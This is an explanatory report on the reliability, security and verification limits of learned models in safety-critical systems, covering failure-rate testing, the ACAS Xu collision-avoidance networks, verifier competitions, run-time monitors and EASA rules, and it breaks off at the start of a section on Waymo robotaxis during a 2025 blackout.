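# Machine-learning models in safety-critical infrastructure: limits of reliability, security and privacy

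## What a learned model can promise and what safety-critical systems demand

Safety-critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, transport and health care, whose failure can injure people or damage property. For most of their history, these systems ran on equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance, first relays and governors and later computer programs made of written rules. Operators now also use learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from data. A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples, and no one writes down the resulting rule. Learned models detect pedestrians for driverless cars, forecast electricity demand and flag odd readings from pumps and turbines. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies,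 describes uses in power generation, transmission, maintenance and household energy management, as well as in traffic routing, flood response and farming.

Learned models are good at finding pedestrians in photographs, a task for which nobody has managed to write reliable rules. But because no one wrote the rules a model follows, engineers find out how it behaves mainly by running it and counting its mistakes, and they learn little from that count about inputs unlike the ones they tried. As a result, models can perform unreliably in unfamiliar conditions, and people who want them to fail have openings to exploit. A model can also reveal parts of the records it was trained on, a risk that ordinary control software hardly has.

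### Fitting a model and testing it

A developer starts with N examples, each an input x with its correct output y, say a photograph and the word "airplane". The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters, of which a modern neural network has millions or billions. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong an output is. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the examples small:

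L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N; θ), y_N)]

The computer runs some of the examples through the formula, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats the step many thousands of times. According to the National Academies, this search rarely ends at zero loss, and a model with zero loss on its training data could still be wrong about the next photograph. Some theorems bound the loss on new data, but they rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

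Developers hold some examples back and score the finished model on those. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) trained a family of image classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Their largest model's top-ranked label was correct on 84.3% of the validation images, and the correct label was among its top five on 97.0%. On 100,000 further test images, the five-label score differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A test score can evidently be a very good forecast, but only of the average result on more photographs from the same source.

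Average accuracy can hide poor performance under particular conditions. A model scores 97% if it is right 97% of the time everywhere, but also if it is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the images and 79% of the time on the remaining tenth, which may be the pictures taken after dark. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, said machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake would harm a pedestrian or a worker.

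The other weakness is the phrase "from the same source". Distribution shift is the term researchers use for any difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it learned from. Even a small shift can make a model perform much worse. The National Academies describe a race in which drones controlled by a learned model beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions won easily.

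Knowing in advance which conditions a model can handle means defining its operating domain, the range of conditions for which its developers trained and tested it. This is simple for a thermostat but hard for a camera, because an image has so many pixels that, compared pixel by pixel, every photograph is far from every other. It is then hard to define which images the training data covers. The domain is also hard to define because, according to the National Academies, many projects train on data collected for another purpose, with no plan for which conditions to include.

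A conventional component comes with a written specification, but for a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the specification is the set of training examples. If an input resembles none of those examples, an inspector has no document to consult about what the component should do. Inspecting the model's parameters helps little, because there are millions of them and their meaning is still largely obscure.

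### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Engineers and journalists both call learned models "probabilistic", and the word runs together three facts with quite different consequences.

It can mean that people know a model's errors only statistically. An engineer may know that a detector misses three pedestrians in a hundred but be unable to predict which three. Everything above about test scores concerns probability in this sense.

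A model's output can itself be a probability, such as 0.9 that the object ahead is a cyclist. This is useful because a control program can slow the car even when the probability is only 0.2. The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the cases given a 0.9 turn out as predicted. But calibration is an average over test data, so a model can be well calibrated on the test set and poorly calibrated in fog.

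Or it can mean that the program draws random numbers while it runs. Language models usually produce text this way, picking each word at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get different answers.

Most models in plants, such as demand forecasters and fault detectors, give the same output for the same input every time once trained. This lets an investigator replay an incident exactly, but it does not make the model reliable. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center explained why for ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and the same explanation applies to learned models. Software does not wear out, and its output for a given input is either always right or always wrong. But inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so failures come at unpredictable times. If a fraction p of the inputs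 leads to failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfectly repeatable program therefore has a failure rate, which depends on both the program and its surroundings. Moving the program to different surroundings changes the rate, even if the code stays the same.

### Where models sit in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In a typical plant, the bottom layer consists of sensors, such as pressure gauges and flow meters, and actuators, such as valves and breakers. The controllers above them are small, rugged computers that read the sensors and adjust the actuators, often many times a second, by fixed rules such as "open the valve further while the level is below the set-point". A supervisory system collects readings from many controllers, displays them to operators in a control room and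 sends new set-points down. Hazardous plants also have a protective system, with its own sensors and logic, used only to shut the process down when a measurement leaves safe limits.

Learned models mostly enter near the top of the control hierarchy. They forecast load, suggest set-points or raise an alarm about unusual pump vibration, and an operator or a conventional controller stands between their output and the physical equipment. In vehicles, a learned detector's output can trigger the brakes within a fraction of a second. The severity of a model's error depends heavily on how directly its output controls the equipment, because this determines how much time anyone has to catch the error and whether anyone is in a position to do so.

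The National Academies define safety as the preservation of the physical well-being of persons, property and the environment. Safety is a matter of degree. Engineers combine how often a harm occurs with how severe it is to get a risk, and call a system safe when the risk is below what society tolerates. The tolerable level varies, and the National Academies observe that it differs for the same aircraft between commercial and military use.

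An average failure rate is not enough to establish security, which is protection against people who intend harm. A failure on one input in a billion hardly matters if inputs arrive by chance, but it does matter if an attacker can find that input and send it at will. Such inputs exist for neural networks. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that a well-known classifier labelled correctly. After researchers changed many of the pixels by amounts too small to notice, the classifier labelled it "ostrich". Researchers call an input deliberately altered in this way an adversarial input.

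Privacy is people's control over information about themselves. A model can be accurate and safe from tampering and still reveal something about a household whose electricity readings were in its training data. Work on reliability, security or privacy does not automatically help the other two.

### Failure rates and how to show them

Much of safety engineering quantifies risk. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. A safety function is a single protective job, such as stopping a train that has passed a red signal. The band is expressed as the chance of failure per demand for functions needed once a year or less, and as dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate more often or continuously.

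| Level | Rare use: chance of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing that would show the hourly upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

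The calculation behind the last column assumes that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester has to run the system without a failure for long enough that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives t = ln 20 / r, or about 3/r. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, t is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the required time to about 4.7/r.

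The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind: fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. It sounds absurdly strict until one multiplies it out. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it amounts to a chance of about one in ten that the failure happens at least once, and an aircraft has many critical systems. (The rule as they cite it left out software faults, which says something about how hard its authors found the problem.)

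Both 1993 papers concluded, by somewhat different routes, that testing cannot show such rates. Butler and Finelli took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also restated the target per input. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so it may fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in every 10¹⁵.

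Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free test should lead a reasonable person to believe. They derived that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of another billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first, unless the observer was already nearly convinced that the program was that reliable.

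Testing faster than real time can save time for functions that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. An emergency function that is rarely needed might therefore benefit, but a flight controller or a car's detector cannot, because the physical world determines how fast its inputs arrive. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and for camera images that usually requires a person to label them.

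Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones stay hidden. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can rule this out. This concern is greater for learned models, because a programmer who fixes a bug changes a few lines, whereas retraining can change every parameter, and with them the answers to inputs the old model got right.

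According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee compared the best image classifier it cites, which is right 97.0% of the time, with safety-critical systems, which commonly have to keep their error rate to 10⁻⁹. Existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap. The comparison has become the study's best-known line, but it is less exact than it looks, because it overstates the gap in some ways and understates it in others.

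The 97.0% score, reported by Tan and Le in 2019, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. A braking program cannot work with five candidate labels. When only the top-ranked label counted, the same model scored 84.3%. However, many ImageNet mistakes are confusions between similar categories, such as two breeds of dog, and would endanger nobody.

The units also differ, since the accuracy is per image, while a target of 10⁻⁹ is usually per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and at 3% error about 1,080 of those get a wrong label. If every wrong label were a dangerous failure, the hourly target would allow an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, so the gap would be far wider than it appears from the committee's figures. One wrong label rarely matters, because a car's camera captures the same pedestrian many times. But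 errors come in runs, because a pedestrian who is hard to make out in one picture is in the same poor light in the next. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires a model of the whole vehicle.

Even if only one wrong label in a million put anyone in danger, the classifier would still make about one dangerous error per thousand hours, a million times the target rate.

How to respond to this is less settled. The committee finds that developers must redesign learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. It wants components that report their uncertainty for each input, recognise inputs outside their competence, tolerate known disturbances and allow engineers to trace an error to its cause. It also accepts that learned components will never be perfect and that system design must allow for this. Better components are worth having, but the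 testing arithmetic favours designing for imperfect ones, because no one could verify by testing that a component had reached 10⁻⁹, even if it had.

### Safe systems from unreliable parts

Defenders of learned models can fairly reply that ordinary software and people fail too. The 1993 papers were about ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidance for airliner software of the time, which declined to set numerical limits for software errors because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Regulators relied on good development practice instead, yet flying is very safe. The National Academies cite a 2022 fatality risk for jets of 0.11 per million flights, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Littlewood and Strigini also remark that surgeons make enough mistakes for a moderately dependable robot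 to lower the risk in some operations.

The reply succeeds against anyone who would hold learned models to a standard of proof that nothing else has met, but it does not put them on a par with conventional software. Airliner software has other evidence in its favour: a written specification, reviewers who can read the code, and designs that change little from one generation to the next. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence too weak to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but it does support reliability to some degree, and most of it is missing for a learned model.

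A stronger form of the reply is that engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear industry guideline that nobody may assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need greater reliability have to add separate protection.

The gain can be large. If a learned model that adjusts a chemical process makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a separate shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the two rates gives one accident in ten million hours, the upper limit of SIL 3. Testing can support both figures with about 3,000 failure-free hours for the model and 30,000 failure-free demands for the shutdown system. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 3,400 years without a failure. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are detected,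 independent and bounded.

Detection is easiest when a simple instrument can measure the effect of an error. A pressure switch, for example, trips at its limit whatever caused the pressure. No such switch can catch a detector's failure to see a pedestrian, so the car depends on another sensor or on the model's own uncertainty estimate. If a model is wrong 3% of the time and only one undetected error in 10,000 outputs is tolerable, the check has to catch 299 of every 300 errors without raising so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention. The National Academies also point out that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs assume the training data already vary in all the important ways in which those inputs will differ, and no one can confirm this before deployment.

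The mathematics depends most heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose three programs vote, and each fails on a fraction p of inputs, where p is one in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or three in 10¹². Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one decision a second, this gives about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Without independence, the same three-program system could fail at any rate up to about 10⁻² an hour.

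The evidence is against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. Coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even if the programmers don't copy each other. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that separate versions bring some gain, but no agreement on how much.

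The same or worse is likely with learned models. Two detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to have the same gaps, and low sun blinds two cameras at once. Six detectors that each miss 3% of pedestrians would together miss fewer than one in a billion if their misses were independent, but no one should expect to find six detectors like that. When several components fail together through a shared weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and this is why a car with a camera often carries radar or lidar too. Tests are also poor at revealing the dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, coincident failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, hundreds of times the rate that independence implies, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely show none.

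Bounding a failure means limiting the harm an error can do before something stops it. A controller can refuse set-points outside a fixed range, and a run-time monitor, which is a separate and simpler check, can override a model whose output would leave safe limits. These devices are attractive partly because engineers can still analyse them by the older methods. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis stays tractable only if few components interact, and only in simple ways. A small monitor comes closer to meeting that condition than the large model it checks.

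A safety-critical system also needs a safe fallback for when its model cannot be trusted. This can be simpler automation, a safe state or a human operator. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually pull over, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a grid operator who disconnects customers to protect equipment may cut the power to people on ventilators at home.

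## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Testing cannot show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. A mathematical proof avoids that limit because it can cover every input in a region at once. Computer scientists have attempted such proofs for neural networks since at least 2010, and have often used a set of prototype networks for keeping drones clear of other aircraft. These networks are close to the best case for proof because they are very small, their inputs are a handful of physical quantities, and a collision is easy to define.

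### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners worldwide carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Engineers have been developing a successor, ACAS X, which has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. The engineers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which the situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the action taken. A computer then scored every action in every situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and the scores were stored in a lookup table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the action with the best score.

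*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table needed over two gigabytes of memory, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it, with its situations as inputs and its scores as the correct outputs. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that the loss function was asymmetric, to keep the actions in the right order of preference. A slightly wrong score does no harm if the best action still scores highest. The first version was a single network, but a later one split the job among 45 networks to make each lookup faster. Together, the 45 networks fit into less than three megabytes.

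The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two inputs select the network, since nine time values and five possible previous advisories make 45 combinations. The other five go into the selected network as numbers, and five scores come out, one for each possible advisory:

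- clear of conflict, meaning that no turn is needed
- weak left or weak right, a turn of 1.5 degrees per second
- strong left or strong right, a turn of 3 degrees per second

The advisory with the lowest score wins. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

Before the networks existed, developers tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs and could fail anywhere between the tested points.

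### How to prove something about a network

Formal verification starts with a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. An example is "if the intruder is close and directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict". A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input in the region, even though there are infinitely many.

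The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Both cases are linear, so fixing the case for every unit reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which standard algorithms can search quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

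A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let x be the input, and let

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x),  y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would be an x in that range for which y is at least 1.5, and there are four cases to search.

| First unit | Second unit | Values of x that fit | Output y | Largest y |
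|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes x on | gives 0 | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| gives 0 | passes −x on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| passes x on | passes −x on | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| gives 0 | gives 0 | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds. If the limit had been 0.5, the first row would have given a counterexample at x = 0.5.

Verifiers save work by calculating bounds before they split the problem into cases. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y cannot exceed 2. This bound is enough to prove that y stays below 2.5, but not that it stays below 1.5. The verifier can prove the lower limit by splitting on the sign of x. When x is positive, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. When x is negative, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. This takes two cases instead of four. The best current verifiers do this on a large scale, with more sophisticated bounds.

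Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, saves work differently. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting units temporarily violate the ReLU rule. To find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5, it first sets every variable to zero. It then raises y to 0.5, which forces h₁ up to 0.5 as well. The sum entering the first unit is still zero, which violates the rule, so Reluplex repairs the unit by raising the sum to 0.5. This makes x equal to 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero, so the search ends without a split. Reluplex splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to fix it. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

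No such shortcut is known that works on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms a, b and c, a single ReLU unit is enough to compute

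1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Add up these results for all n clauses, and the network can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a method that is. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and a particular network may be much easier.

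### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. The table gives seven of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
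| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | both hold | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

The remaining three properties held, and verifying each took between 5.5 and 50 hours. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

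The two properties were refuted for different reasons. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

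### Unsafe encounters in closed loop

These properties concern a single calculation by a single network, an approach researchers call open-loop, so none of them guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. A real encounter is a closed loop. The aircraft turns in response to the advisory, the turn changes the distance and angles, and a second later the new values go into a network again, possibly a different one.

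In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole control loop was safe. To make the task as easy for the system as they could, they assumed that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed each advisory instantly. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, just outside the system's range. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

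Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, heading, speeds and previous advisory. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeated this step until it either found no possible earlier positions or reached positions beyond the system's range. In the first case, no encounter could end in that group. In the second, the program had found a complete path to a collision. To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks, so they replayed each suspicious path on the original networks without rounding.

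They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder was coming from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to +180 degrees, so the network's input jumped even though the direction had barely changed. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

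The first encounter shows most clearly why properties of single outputs could not rule out such cases. A property that requires a turn when an intruder approaches does not help if the turn comes too late, which depends on speeds and turning rates that are not part of the network. In the other two encounters, the fault lies in a sequence of advisories, and a verifier could approve each one and still miss that two of them cancel out.

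It is harder to say how much these collisions matter in practice. Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. Unlike real air traffic, the random encounters gave equal weight to all speeds and angles, and the networks were an early prototype. But collisions under perfect conditions are a bad sign, and random simulation missed the more extreme ones. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no drone flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by how far they reduce the total number of collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter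 with the intruder from behind.

Bak and Tran proved safety in one case: with rounded inputs, the system never led to a collision for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision. They suggest that rounding could help with certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which a program can check entry by entry whatever the network's size or design. This works only when there are few inputs, so it suits a collision-avoidance system but not a network that processes camera images.

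### Larger networks and harder properties

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the thirteen competing tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including those that Reluplex had left unfinished, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first property. The networks satisfied the property being checked in 139 of the queries and violated it in the other 47.

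Results on image networks are more mixed. One benchmark uses vision transformers, a common modern design, which contributors shrank to two or three layers to make them verifiable. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The competition's winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of 200 properties about them, with a time limit of 100 seconds per property. On another benchmark, which uses three networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the 45.

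These image properties are also much weaker than they may sound. A typical one requires the label for a particular photograph to stay the same if every pixel changes by up to some small amount. Proving this rules out one kind of adversarial input near that photograph. It doesn't establish that the network recognises traffic signs, and a photograph taken a second later needs a new proof. For ACAS Xu, "close and directly ahead" translates into a range of distances and a range of angles. Nobody can write down the corresponding range of pixel values for "there is a pedestrian in the picture", so the verifier has no property to check, however fast the computer.

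One attempt to get round the problem uses a second neural network that generates pictures. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator produces a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the network under test estimates that distance correctly. The generator takes only five numbers as input, so the region to be verified is easy to define. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving eight and refuting twelve. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, which leave out many things found on real roads.

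Computer rounding causes a subtler problem. Proofs normally treat a network's numbers as exact, but a chip rounds after every operation, and two chips may round differently. A proved property can therefore fail in the aircraft when two scores are nearly equal. Reluplex also used rounded numbers, for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues admit that this is not a guarantee. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so in principle two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. The 2026 rules test counterexamples against the original property without tolerance. A counterexample whose output falls just short of violating the property still earns points, but no longer counts as evidence against a tool that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues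 concede that the verdict in borderline cases can still depend on numerical details of how the network is run.

The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is valid, but there is no equally simple way to check a claim that a property holds. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, 77 more than the winner could prove. The benchmark contains hardly any properties with known counterexamples, so the organisers had no good way to tell whether ACT was right. Requiring tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check would solve this, and the organisers name it as a longer-term goal.

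In 2026, AI systems wrote long mathematical proofs for proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check every step. This progress does not seem to have carried over directly to neural networks. According to Daggitt (2026), writing a network down in a proof assistant can crash the program, because even small networks now have tens of millions of parameters. Daggitt (2025) says that networks also have no meaningful parts that a proof could deal with one at a time, and describes an approach that uses a proof assistant for the network's surroundings, such as the physics of flight, and a specialised verifier for the network itself.

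AI has had a more visible effect on the verifiers. Vibecheck, which placed second in 2026, took Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Bak also co-wrote the closed-loop study. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and, unlike the winner, gave no wrong answers. Checkable proofs would be especially useful for a tool like this because users would not have to trust its code.

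### Run-time monitors

Engineers can limit what a network is able to do even if nobody can prove that it is safe. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s (it is unrelated to the simplex method used in Reluplex). A complex controller, which may be a learned model, normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks the machine's state many times a second. If the state comes too close to a safety boundary, the monitor switches control to a backup controller, which performs worse but is simple enough to verify.

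The design depends on calculating that boundary correctly. Engineers first work out which states are recoverable, meaning that the backup can still keep the machine safe from them. The monitor must switch to the backup early enough that the machine remains recoverable whatever the complex controller does before the next check.

Suppose a delivery vehicle is driving towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 10 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the vehicle could travel 1.0 metre and reach 10.2 metres per second, and it would then need 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller when the obstacle is 11.4 metres away.

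The guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on the learned controller. The vehicle stops in time even if the model is badly trained or an attacker has altered it. But the guarantee does depend on the brakes. On a wet road that halves their effect, the vehicle needs 21.8 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 11.4 metres will switch much too late.

Safety also depends on the sensors. If the monitor and both controllers use the same rangefinder, and it reports 30 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away, the monitor does not intervene. Engineers can allow for a known maximum error by moving the boundary outwards, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether. A shared sensor failure is a common-cause failure, and verifying the backup controller more thoroughly does not prevent it.

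A wide margin makes the backup take over more often, and a vehicle that brakes hard for no visible reason endangers the one behind it. In some situations, no boundary exists. Bak and Tran point out that a collision-avoidance system can be unsafe if the intruder is faster than the drone and manoeuvres to hit it. Engineers then have to assume something about how the other aircraft will behave, and the guarantee holds only while that assumption is true.

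### European aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, but in September 2026 the two main documents were still proposals (EASA, 2026). One, a notice from November 2025 (NPA 2025-07), gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The other, from June 2026, is the proposed third issue of a concept paper that gives technical guidance.

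EASA sorts AI applications into four levels. At Level 0, AI processes information with no link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A network that advised a drone's remote pilot would presumably belong to Level 1, and one that steered the drone itself to Level 2 or 3. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the 2025 notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from data, with or without labelled answers. The ACAS Xu networks learned from labelled answers, in the form of a table of correct scores. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, and left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

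EASA does not intend to accept less safety in return for the benefits of AI. It wants evidence that a system performs reliably within a declared operating domain, including in abnormal and borderline conditions, and that its developers chose and labelled the training data carefully. It also wants operators to watch for declining performance in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A software tool may not need its own approval if something else fully and independently verifies its results. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

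## Robotaxis in San Francisco's blackout and at school buses

EASA's doubt about simply placing a human in the loop also applies to roads. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote operations centre, where an agent answers it or suggests the safest action but does not take control of the car. Agents usually respond promptly, and the car drives on. During a major power cut one evening in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the agents could not keep up, and some of the waiting cars blocked streets.

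### The evening of 20 December 2025

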